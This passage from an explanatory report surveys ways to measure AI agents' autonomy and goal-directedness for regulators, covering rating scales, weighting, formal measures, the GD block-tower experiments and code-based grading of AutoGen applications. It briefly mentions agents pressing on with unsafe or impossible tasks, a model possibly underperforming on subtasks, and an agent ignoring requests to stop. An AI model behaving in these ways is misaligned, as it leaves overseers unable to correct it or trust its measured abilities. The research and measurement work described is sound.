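| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
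| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves alone, but people start and end its games and deal with technical faults. Its one goal is to win, which takes a long sequence of moves, and its effects stay within one game. ChatGPT-3.5 needs a person to start each task and check the result, and it can affect the world only through what people do with its answers. It covers several domains, including translation and advice.

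Claude with tools carries out longer sequences of actions without direct supervision. It still works mainly through people, but it can operate software directly. Waymo drives without human control, though it may ask for remote help in unusual cases. It physically affects traffic and must balance safety, speed and comfort. It scores only 2 for generality because all its tasks involve driving.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned these scores by judgement. They give reasons for each, but they used no scoring procedure and did not test whether other reviewers would agree. Some scores are open to dispute even under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own definitions. Level 3 for goal complexity requires an agent to split a complex goal into subgoals. They give ChatGPT-3.5 that level, although they say it lacks the reasoning to do this when a request is complex enough. They give AlphaGo a 1 for efficacy because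 the rules of Go limit what it can do, but a reviewer who gave more weight to its control over who wins might call its impact intermediate and give it a 2.

Evaluations in this field often rely on untested judgement. *Measurement Without Validity* surveyed 55 published evaluations of agents and found that 26 report no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) gives more detailed scoring instructions. It has seven dimensions, each scored from 0 to 5, with a yes-or-no test for each level. Presgraves scores every dimension twice, once while the system is working on a user's task and once while it is idle. To reach level 4 while idle, a system must keep producing its own activity after all prompts, schedules and outside events are removed. But Presgraves was the only rater and also developed Airi, the companion system that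 ranked first of the six scored. Clear tests may help raters agree, but nobody has yet checked whether these tests do.

### Why a total needs weights

A regulator who can closely supervise only one of the four systems might choose it by adding up each system's scores. The totals are 7 for AlphaGo, 10 for ChatGPT-3.5, 13 for Claude and 14 for Waymo. Waymo comes first by one point, but only because simple addition gives all four dimensions equal weight.

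Let generality have a weight of *w*, while the other dimensions keep a weight of 1:

- Waymo: 4 + 4 + 4 + 2*w* = 12 + 2*w*
- Claude: 3 + 3 + 4 + 3*w* = 10 + 3*w*

The totals are equal when *w* is 2, and Claude ranks higher when *w* is greater than 2. When *w* is 3, for example, Claude has 19 and Waymo has 18.

The order reverses because each system scores higher on at least one dimension. Waymo is one level higher on both autonomy and efficacy, Claude is one level higher on generality, and they tie on goal complexity. Ranking them requires deciding whether Claude's extra level of generality matters more than Waymo's two extra levels combined, which can't be determined from the profiles alone.

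Some rankings do not depend on the weights. Claude equals or exceeds ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension, so it ranks higher whatever positive weights the regulator chooses. Claude and Waymo also both outrank AlphaGo under any positive weights. The order of the other three pairs depends on the weights. For example, even ChatGPT-3.5, a kind of chatbot that Bent would not call an agent at all, ranks above Waymo once generality has a weight above 5.

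The right weights depend on what the ranking is for. A road safety authority might give generality almost no weight, while a labour ministry might give it a lot, since an agent that can do many kinds of work could displace more workers. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) rates software platforms from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions and adds the scores with equal weights. It defends equal weights for an overview of the market, but recommends that a company choosing a platform set weights for its own workload, for instance by comparing the dimensions two at a time.

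Choosing weights still doesn't justify adding the levels, because they are ordinal. If Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had numbered the generality levels 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, Claude's equally weighted total would be 15, one more than Waymo's. A weighted sum makes sense only if we know how much each step on each dimension is worth in a common unit, such as expected harm. The efficacy matrix has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it in effect adds a level of impact to a type of environment.

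### Ways to avoid a total

A regulator can keep the whole profile, which loses no information. Presgraves calls the profile the meaningful output of the Autonomous Agency Scale, though the scheme also reports averages, which can hide where two systems differ. On tasks started by a user, Apple's Siri and ChatGPT have identical scores on six dimensions, and Siri is one level higher on the seventh, which covers how a system perceives and uses its surroundings. Their averages, 1.71 for Siri and 1.57 for ChatGPT, could wrongly suggest that Siri is slightly more agentic in general.

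A regulator who uses a profile still has to decide which combinations of scores trigger a duty. Four scales with six levels each allow 1,296 combinations, and no legislature will write a separate rule for each.

Another option is to classify each system by its highest score. Claude and Waymo would then be at level 4, and AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 at level 3. A low score on one dimension couldn't offset a worrying score on another. However, the rule treats level 4 as equally serious on every scale. It would also put an unsupervised program that plays a closed game at level 5, the top of the scale, solely because of its autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard full autonomy as acceptable only for a well-aligned system with limited capabilities and wholly contained effects. A game-playing program could meet those conditions. The highest score also doesn't reflect combinations, which Chan and colleagues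 think matter most.

Thresholds on each dimension avoid several of these problems. A duty might apply, for example, to any agent that scores at least 3 on both autonomy and efficacy. It would cover Claude and Waymo but exempt AlphaGo, which can't affect anything outside its game, and ChatGPT-3.5, which scores 2 on both. Like a single cut-off, this rule needs only the order of the levels, and it doesn't require comparing levels of autonomy with levels of efficacy. Different duties can use different dimensions. Efficacy might determine safety controls, and generality might determine how many sectors a rule should cover.

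Thresholds also have drawbacks. Claude is exactly at the cut-off on both dimensions, so a reviewer who scored either one level lower would exempt it. An agent with autonomy 5 and efficacy 2 would also be exempt, however worrying its autonomy. Choosing cut-offs involves a value judgement, as choosing weights does, but lawyers and the public can argue about "an agent that makes lasting changes without a person approving each one" more easily than about a weight of 2. Thresholds therefore seem the best fit for scales like these, provided reviewers can agree on the levels near each cut-off.

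### Dimensions that overlap

A profile is most useful when each score adds new information. If two dimensions partly measure the same thing, any total counts the overlap twice, which gives it unstated extra weight. A rule that sets a threshold on each of those dimensions may in practice impose only one condition.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale overlaps with generality because it counts tasks. A system moves from level 1 to level 2 when it can do a range of tasks instead of one, even if its user watches it just as closely. Autonomy also overlaps with efficacy. Suppose a warehouse robot moves goods by itself, and its owner then requires a worker to carry out each move it proposes. The robot's autonomy falls because a person now decides what happens, and its efficacy falls because its environment is now mediated instead of physical.

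Shavit and colleagues have a similar difficulty with generality. They say it is distinct from agenticness, but their definition of goal complexity includes the range of goals a system can achieve. To illustrate environmental complexity, they contrast a system that plays any board game expertly with one that plays only chess, which is a difference in generality. Lassiter and Bent place generality under learning and adaptation, although an agent may be able to do many things without learning anything new.

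The instruments overlap too. Lassiter and Bent list the Tool Dexterity Index, which scores how well an agent chooses among its tools, under both environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour, so an agent that improved only at choosing tools could score higher on both. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) goes further by examining autonomy as a function of task complexity, measured by the number of steps in a workflow. Feng and colleagues' unsupervised calculator agent would score low on autonomy under such a measure.

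Comparing schemes can also make them look more alike or more different than they are, since authors use different words for similar things. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) tabulates the characteristics that different authors attribute to agentic AI. It notes that one group never names "workflow optimization" but does describe task management. The person making the table has to decide whether these count as the same characteristic.

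Real links between dimensions make overlap harder to detect. Bent notes that an agent with a better memory can build a better model of its environment, and that learning helps it pursue more complex goals. Scores on those dimensions should therefore tend to rise together even if each measures something distinct. But they may also rise together because of a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a system influences every score. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* treats very similar scores on distinct dimensions as a sign of this effect. Separating the two explanations would require several raters and, ideally, a test of each dimension that doesn't rely on raters. In that study, nobody kept the individual raters' scores, so even the agreement between raters can't be calculated.

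### The system or its deployment?

The dimensions also differ in how much they depend on the deployment, and efficacy depends on it heavily. If Waymo's software drove a simulated car, its efficacy would fall from 4 to 2, assuming the same causal impact, because its environment would no longer be physical. Its goal complexity and generality would stay the same because it would still balance the same aims and do the same kind of work.

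On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, autonomy depends on both the system and its deployment, because the scale counts both tasks and supervision. Among Chan and colleagues' characteristics, directness of impact depends on whether a deployer puts a person between the system and the world, while goal-directedness and long-term planning depend, by definition, on how developers designed or trained the system.

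Goal complexity and generality are the dimensions closest to capability, but they depend on both the model and its scaffold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that memory can raise goal complexity by letting an agent carry out longer plans. A deployer can also use a system for far fewer tasks than it can do. A general-purpose model that a shop allows only to process refunds might score 3 for generality based on its abilities but 1 based on its use, and the scale doesn't specify which to report.

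For these reasons, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call profiles dynamic and recommend reassessing agents regularly for each deployment. They say efficacy rises sharply when a company builds an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users. But their matrix can't reflect that change because it doesn't include the number of users. They also leave open how much an agent has to change before it counts as a different agent and needs a new profile.

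A regulator that wanted usable profiles would need to collect scores from both developers and deployers. A developer could report goal complexity and generality once for each combination of model and scaffold. Only the deployer knows which tools the agent has, where it works and who approves its actions, so the deployer would have to report autonomy and efficacy, and update those scores whenever any of these changed.

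## Formal measures of goal-directedness and influence

The levels and profiles described so far rely on a reviewer's judgement. Researchers have also proposed formulas that would calculate a system's agency, or part of it, from its behaviour or its effects. Most of them measure goal-directedness, which can mean either how well a goal explains what a system does or how fully a system uses its abilities towards a goal that someone has set. Another measure, empowerment, captures how much influence a system has. Two inspectors using the same formula will get the same answer if they start from the same data and make the same modelling choices, but those choices can change the answer a great deal.

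### The intentional stance

Most measures of goal-directedness build on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can predict what a thing will do from its construction and the laws of physics, which Dennett calls the physical stance, or by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires, which he calls the intentional stance. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) turns this into the rule that we should interpret a system as an agent if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour better than the physical stance does.

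*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates the rule with examples adapted from Dennett. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola a falling stone follows, whereas saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. A mechanical description of the network that picks AlphaGo's moves would be a vast list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well. On this view, calling a system an agent means only that a goal is a useful way to explain what the system does, and makes no claim about consciousness.

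### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a probability. Their "device" hypothesis holds that a system follows rules that link inputs directly to actions, such as "turn right at a wall". Their "agent" hypothesis holds that it has a goal and usually takes the best action towards it, with occasional mistakes. Each hypothesis gives some probability to the behaviour that an observer has recorded. If both seem equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

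P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times as probable under the device hypothesis as under the agent hypothesis. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent hypothesis, giving a probability of about 99.9% that it was an agent.

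On another path, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The odds favored the agent hypothesis by nearly 100,000 to 1, more strongly than for the direct path to the magenta balloon. This is because the blue balloon was hard to reach by accident and a longer path supplies more evidence. The formula therefore measures how confident an observer should be that something is an agent, not how much agency it has. A regulator could not conclude that a system scoring 0.99 is more agentic than one scoring 0.9.

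The answer also depends on which agents the observer considers. In one case the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned around and went to the green one. The agent hypothesis predicted this path far better than the device hypothesis if it allowed for changes of goal, but worse if it didn't.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Two systems can behave identically even though one suits a goal only by accident. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. They argue that Orseau and colleagues' method, which considers only what a system actually does, may wrongly classify the rock as an agent. If the pipe were wider, the rock would not adjust. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing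 actions, if their actions influenced the world differently.

Their simplest case is a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can head left or right. It ends up where it intended with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

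Heading left gives 0.30, so right is better. Suppose an experimenter makes the ice so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. Heading left now gives 0.70 and heading right gives 0.30. The mouse is an agent by this definition if and only if it switches to heading left. In symbols, the test is whether π(*p* = 0.75) differs from π(*p* = 0.25), where π is the mouse's policy. As a check, the experimenter can disconnect the mouse's choices from their effects. An agent should then stop adapting, because its choices no longer make a difference.

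The test gives a yes or no, so it can't grade systems, but it may help regulators identify what a system is trying to influence. Kenton and colleagues consider a recommender that picks content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. An earlier analysis had judged this design safe because the recommender seemed to have no incentive to change people's opinions. But if the developers built the user model from past clicks, a change in how content affects people's opinions would change the model and therefore the recommendations. By this test, the recommender would then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

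A drawback for regulators is that the test often doesn't count the product alone as an agent. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies no longer change after training. Agents built on language models may be an exception, since they may change their plans without retraining when a user tells them that a tool now works differently.

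### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a graded measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It compares how well a goal predicts a system's choices with how well random guessing does. The researcher first writes the suspected goal as a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a value. For every level of success at that goal, the method then constructs the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This keeps the prediction from assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of success. The score comes from whichever of these models best predicts what the system did:

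MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(*D*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual behaviour, *D* is a decision with *n* options, and π_β(*D*) is the probability that the model gives the option the system chose. β sets how reliably the model pursues the goal. The formula sums the gain over random guessing across all decisions and averages it (E) over the system's behaviour.

Suppose a mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and heads towards it 80% of the time. The best model also predicts 80%, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally predictable from the same utility function.

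MEG has some properties a regulator would want. It is zero when a system can't affect the outcome in question, and it doesn't change if the researcher doubles all the utilities. But its maximum grows with the number of decisions. Ten choices like the mouse's would raise the maximum to 6.9, so a score of 0.69 could mean perfect pursuit of a goal in one task and weak pursuit in another.

Easy goals also produce low scores. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a small grid where wind sometimes pushed the agent towards a cliff along one edge. As they enlarged the target area from one square to four, the best possible behaviour scored lower, because more kinds of behaviour would reach the target and success became weaker evidence of a goal. A legal threshold based on MEG would therefore have to specify the task as well as the score.

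The measure is hard to apply to language models because the researcher has to decide which outcomes might be goals. Any completely predictable system counts as perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model against the text it produces would not be very informative. If the researcher overlooks the outcome a system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

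Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that ordinary descriptions of goals are too vague for such formulas. A mouse seeking cheese might want this piece or any piece, now or later, and each is a different goal. Goals are even harder to identify when several agents interact. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, that mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To find out which, a researcher has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An office where several AI agents work with people would pose the same difficulty on a larger scale.

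*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a simpler calculation. It takes the probability that pursuing a randomly chosen goal well would produce a given policy, and divides it by the probability that choosing actions at random would produce the same policy. A trained classifier estimates this ratio. For language models, Xu and Rivera used a rough analogy, training some copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on every token (a word or part of a word) in a text and others on only a few. The classifier could distinguish the two kinds of copy by their internal activity, including on a second set of maths problems. This shows that the classifier can detect a training method, but not that training on fewer tokens makes a model more goal-directed.

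### Separating willingness from ability

The mouse that misses the cheese a fifth of the time might have a poor sense of smell or might be only weakly drawn to cheese. MEG gives the same score in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them by defining goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities towards a given goal. This is willingness only in a behavioural sense, and implies nothing about feelings. Their formula is:

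GD = (E[*R*] − E[*R*₀]) / (E[*R*\*] − E[*R*₀])

*R* is the model's result on a task, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the best result the model could get by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means the model uses all its relevant ability, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random stacking gives 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 18 cm, and it builds 17.4 cm. It achieves 2.4 cm of the possible 3 cm improvement over random stacking, so its score is 0.8. A less skilled model that could build only 16.5 cm, and does, scores 1 despite building a shorter tower. Capability measures such as time horizons would rank the two models in the opposite order.

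To estimate *R*\*, Everitt and colleagues tested the required skills separately. In their information-gathering task, a model gets three, four or five simulated blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement is typically off by about a tenth, but the model can measure any number of times. In one subtask, it only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers recorded its errors, then simulated 10,000 attempts in which a builder with those errors picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of those towers is *R*\*.

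They also set three other tasks:

- In the cognitive-effort task, the model knows the heights and must divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- In the plan-and-execute task, it must also build the towers, while the program replaces a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts irrelevant text from Wikipedia.
- The combined task also hides the heights, so the model has to measure, plan and build.

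Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

The models' most common mistake was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block significantly less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but started building without doing so. In another run, it measured the two most promising blocks four times each and built the tallest possible tower.

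The scores separated willingness from ability to some extent. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified tower almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on the same task but scored very high, because they did about as well as their separate skills allowed.

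Longer tasks mean longer conversations, which can also make models perform worse. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length doesn't fully explain the shortfall, at least for Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash did a little better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told its answer didn't matter, but encouragement didn't bring it up to its estimated full ability.

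The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. However, every task involved stacking blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say that establishing the measure would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. The method also assumes that models do their best on the subtasks. If a model held back on them, the method would underestimate its ability and overstate its goal-directedness. A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals of its own, because it may reflect a competing goal. For example, training to keep answers short could discourage patient measuring.

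These models are now well out of date, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication on newer ones. The closest later work is Arghal, Chen and colleagues' *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes, and trained a small network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, a map of where the model took itself, the walls and the target to be.

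On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the reconstructed map. An evaluator who looked only at behaviour could therefore mistake an inaccurate map for a lack of goal-directedness. The figure is probably too high, because a wrong move can match a faulty map by chance, particularly in open mazes, where two of the four directions are often equally good. Arghal and colleagues also placed a useless key in some mazes, and the model picked it up in 17% of runs. They suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

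*Just Do It!?* (2025) measures "blind goal-directedness", the tendency of agents that operate computers to pursue a task even when it is unsafe or impossible. The average rate across the models tested was 80.8%. Everitt and colleagues test whether a model does enough, while this test checks whether it stops when it should. An agent could fail both by doing careless work on a task it should have refused. A law that referred only to "goal-directedness" would leave unclear which failing it covered.

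### Influence measured in bits

Empowerment measures how much an agent could affect its surroundings, whatever its goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. As *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines it, empowerment is the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes afterwards. Written for later states of the world, the formula is:

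Empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*)

*A* is the action, *S* is the later state, and *p*(*a*) is how often the agent chooses each action. The mutual information *I* is how much someone who saw only the later state would learn about the action. It is usually measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely options. Empowerment is zero if every action leads to the same state, and it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions if each one reliably leads to a different state.

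*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) explains why the formula takes a maximum. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 have the same effect and one has a different effect. If it chooses at random, the result almost never varies, and the mutual information is about 0.08 bits. If it uses the unusual action half the time, the mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit, which is the agent's empowerment. Taking the maximum suits safety work because an action counts even if the agent hardly ever takes it.

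Empowerment is of limited use for governance because it depends on how many distinguishable results an agent can produce, regardless of how much they matter. An agent that can set a document in any of 16 fonts has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of empowerment. An agent that can only switch a town's electricity on or off has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If a rule imposed stricter duties at higher empowerment, the agent that chooses fonts would face stricter duties than the agent that controls the electricity.

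A regulator could try to fix this by restricting which results count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a "sensor" that selects the relevant parts of the future state. If the sensor registers only whether the town has power, the font menu scores 0 bits and the switch still scores 1. But a switch for one garden shed would also score 1 bit on a sensor that registered the shed's power, so someone still has to judge how bad each result would be, much as reviewers do when they rate causal impact for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix.

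Measuring people's empowerment may be more useful for oversight than measuring how many things an agent can do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates how much a human can influence future states, treating a robot's behaviour as part of the human's environment. An agent that ignored requests to stop would reduce its user's score.

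### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that all such measurements depend on a reference frame, meaning a set of choices that an observer makes before measuring. Motion also depends on a reference frame, since a passenger sitting on a train is still relative to the seat but moving relative to the track. Abel and colleagues start from a standard account in which an agent has four properties, and argue that each depends on the frame.

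An agent must have a boundary. When a person holds a stick, an observer can count the stick as part of the person or of the surroundings. For an AI system, the boundary might enclose the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and moving the boundary can change which behaviour counts as optimal.

An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. The results of formal methods for finding the source depend on which variables the researcher includes in the model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge of their own method. If the model leaves out a real decision but includes its effects, their method labels the effects as decisions.

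Behaviour alone can't rule out trivial goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. A utility function that values every outcome equally is consistent with anything a system does. Excluding such goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help predict the system's behaviour.

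Finally, an agent adapts its behavior to its inputs. A program that brakes at red lights and drives on at green ones changes its output with its input but always follows the same rule. Whether it is adaptive depends on whether the observer requires the rule to change or only the output.

Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically, without a formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame. They call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, since some frames predict behaviour much better than others. But other researchers share their doubts. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and questions whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, because a score measures only how well a formal model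 fits the system.

A regulator can address this by specifying the reference frame in a rule. Speed also depends on a reference frame, but speed limits work because the law measures speed relative to the road. A rule for AI agents could define the agent as the model, scaffold and tools as sold. It could attribute to the agent every action that no person approved, take the goal from the user's request, and count any change of plan during a task as adaptation. Shared definitions would make the measure more reliable because inspectors would be more likely to agree.

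If a law fixed the frame for measuring agency, such as the agent's goal and the system's boundary, the measure would not necessarily be valid. A rule that took the goal from the user's request would miss any other goal the agent had picked up in training. Companies could also design products around the frame, for instance by selling one system as several smaller ones, because the boundary alone can determine the score, as with ExxonMobil's data-repair system. The road is an obvious frame for speed because drivers, pedestrians and police all care about motion relative to it. AI agents have no equally obvious frame, so legislators would have to choose and defend one.

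### What a regulator would need to obtain

| Measure | What it needs | Could a regulator get it for a deployed product? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-or-device probability | Records of inputs and actions, a model of the environment, and lists of possible goals and rules | Records, if the deployer keeps them; complete lists only for narrow products |
| Adaptation test | Experiments that change what actions do and let the system find out | Yes, in a test copy, for a few chosen tools |
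| MEG | Possible goals, and a way to run other behaviours in the same environment | Only for simple simulated settings |
| Xu and Rivera's classifier | The model's internal activity, and comparison models with different training | Only for open models or with the developer's help |
| GD | Many scored runs of a task and its subtasks | Yes, for tasks that divide cleanly into parts |
| Empowerment | A model of how each action changes the results that count | Roughly, from the agent's tools and permissions |

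GD is the most practical of these for a regulator, because an inspector needs only to run the product and score the results. For example, an inspector could test a refund agent on looking up orders, checking the refund policy and issuing payments separately, then on the whole job. The inspector would have to repeat the tests when the developer changed the model or scaffold, and work without clear subtasks would be hard to score.

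The adaptation test is also feasible in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the product where mistakes do no harm. An inspector could swap the functions of two tools, tell the agent about the change and see whether it adjusts its plan accordingly. MEG and the agent-or-device comparison are much further from practical use, because no one can list every goal that an agent with access to the open web might pursue.

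Even a good measure of goal-directedness would not cover supervision. To judge how autonomous an agent is, a regulator would also have to examine how its developers built it and how people use it.

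## Rating an agent from its code and documentation

An inspector can learn a lot about how developers built an agent without running it, by reading its code or what its developer has published about it. Both methods require few resources, and a badly behaved agent can't do damage during the test because it isn't running. They mainly reveal permitted autonomy, because developers record permissions in program settings and help pages.

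### The settings that decide a grade

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) grade agents from their orchestration code, the part of the scaffold that passes text between the model, its tools and its user. They worked with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents. Developers can choose from AutoGen's settings instead of writing everything themselves, so an inspector knows where to look.

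The scheme gives each of five attributes one of three grades for autonomy. Actions and environment describe the agent's possible impact, while orchestration, human involvement and observability describe how well people can oversee it.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Code execution is off | Code execution is off, but the prompt tells the agent to execute set functions | Nothing turns code execution off |
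| Environment | Runs in a container, with no browser settings | Runs in a container, with browser settings | Runs outside a container |
| Orchestration | One round or automatic reply at most | A limit above one | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Human input "always" | Input only on termination, or a mixture | Human input "never" |
| Observability | A display for the user | Logs or similar records | Neither |

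Code execution gets the highest grade because an agent that can write and run programs can do anything software can do. A container keeps a program from directly changing the machine it runs on, but by default the program can still reach the internet. The "always" setting makes an agent ask for human input after every step. But a developer can add an automatic reply that lets the agent continue after a delay, so even the lowest grade doesn't guarantee that a person took part.

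Cihon and colleagues call all of this autonomy, but their first two attributes are closer to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy. Only the oversight attributes concern how much people are involved.

### Ten applications

Three researchers tried the scheme on ten AutoGen applications and then agreed on a grade for each attribute. Five of the applications were the AutoGen-dependent projects with the most stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers chose the other five because they considered them significant.

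| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

Two applications, Letta and Langflow, received the highest grade on everything except observability. GPT-Academic's grades varied more. It always consults its user, but it runs outside a container and doesn't limit how long its agents can interact.

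Seven of the ten applications received the grade for never consulting the user, but at least one of the seven still involves a person, because an application can contain several agents with different settings. Cihon and colleagues describe two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG_Ollama, as each having one agent that requires a human and others that work without one. Under their own rules, both should receive the middle grade, but the consensus grades were "never" for Dream Team and "always" for GraphRAG_Ollama, the two ends of the scale.

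The study also suggests that defaults matter. AutoGen runs code in a container by default, and Cihon and colleagues report that most applications kept the framework's defaults. They name Composio as an exception because it consistently ran code outside the container. This account is hard to reconcile with their finding that seven applications run outside a container, unless much of the difference comes from how reviewers judged access to other systems, which Cihon and colleagues say was difficult to grade consistently.

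### Agreement beyond chance

Raters who guessed would still agree some of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic for three or more raters, corrects for this:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over all the items they rated. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, found by squaring each grade's share of all the ratings and adding the squares. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

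Suppose three raters grade ten agents as "middle" or "higher". They are unanimous on eight agents and split two to one on the other two. In a split, one of the three pairs of raters agrees, so *P* is (8 + 2 × ⅓) / 10 = 0.87. If each grade makes up half of the 30 ratings, *P*ₑ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and kappa is 0.73. But if 25 of the ratings are "higher", *P*ₑ rises to 0.72 and kappa falls to 0.52. The raters disagreed equally often in both cases, but kappa is lower in the second because raters who usually choose "higher" will often agree by chance.

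This probably explains part of the low kappa for actions, where eight of the ten applications have the same consensus grade. If the individual ratings were spread in the same way, chance agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean that 78% of pairs agreed. The same calculation for orchestration gives 80%, although its kappa is more than twice as high. The individual ratings were probably less lopsided than the consensus, so the actual agreement on actions may well be below 78%.

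The other part of the explanation is that no single setting records what an agent can do. Developers can write their own tools or bring in a second framework, and reviewers have to find and understand each one. An agent with code execution turned off could still delete customer accounts through a custom tool. By contrast, reviewers can look up the limit on rounds and the human input setting, each in a single line, and they agreed most on these attributes.

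Observability was difficult to rate for a different reason. Nearly every application keeps some record of what its agents do, but a log that helps a developer fix bugs may be useless to the person whose files the agent is editing. Reviewers had to judge whom each record would help.

When the grades for all five attributes were pooled, kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial agreement. The average of the five separate kappas is only 0.54. Pooling probably explains the gap, because raters who all expect high grades for actions and lower ones for observability will appear to agree beyond chance even if they can't tell one agent from another. A regulator comparing agents on one attribute should therefore rely on that attribute's own kappa. Ten applications are too few to estimate any of these figures precisely.

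### Automating the inspection

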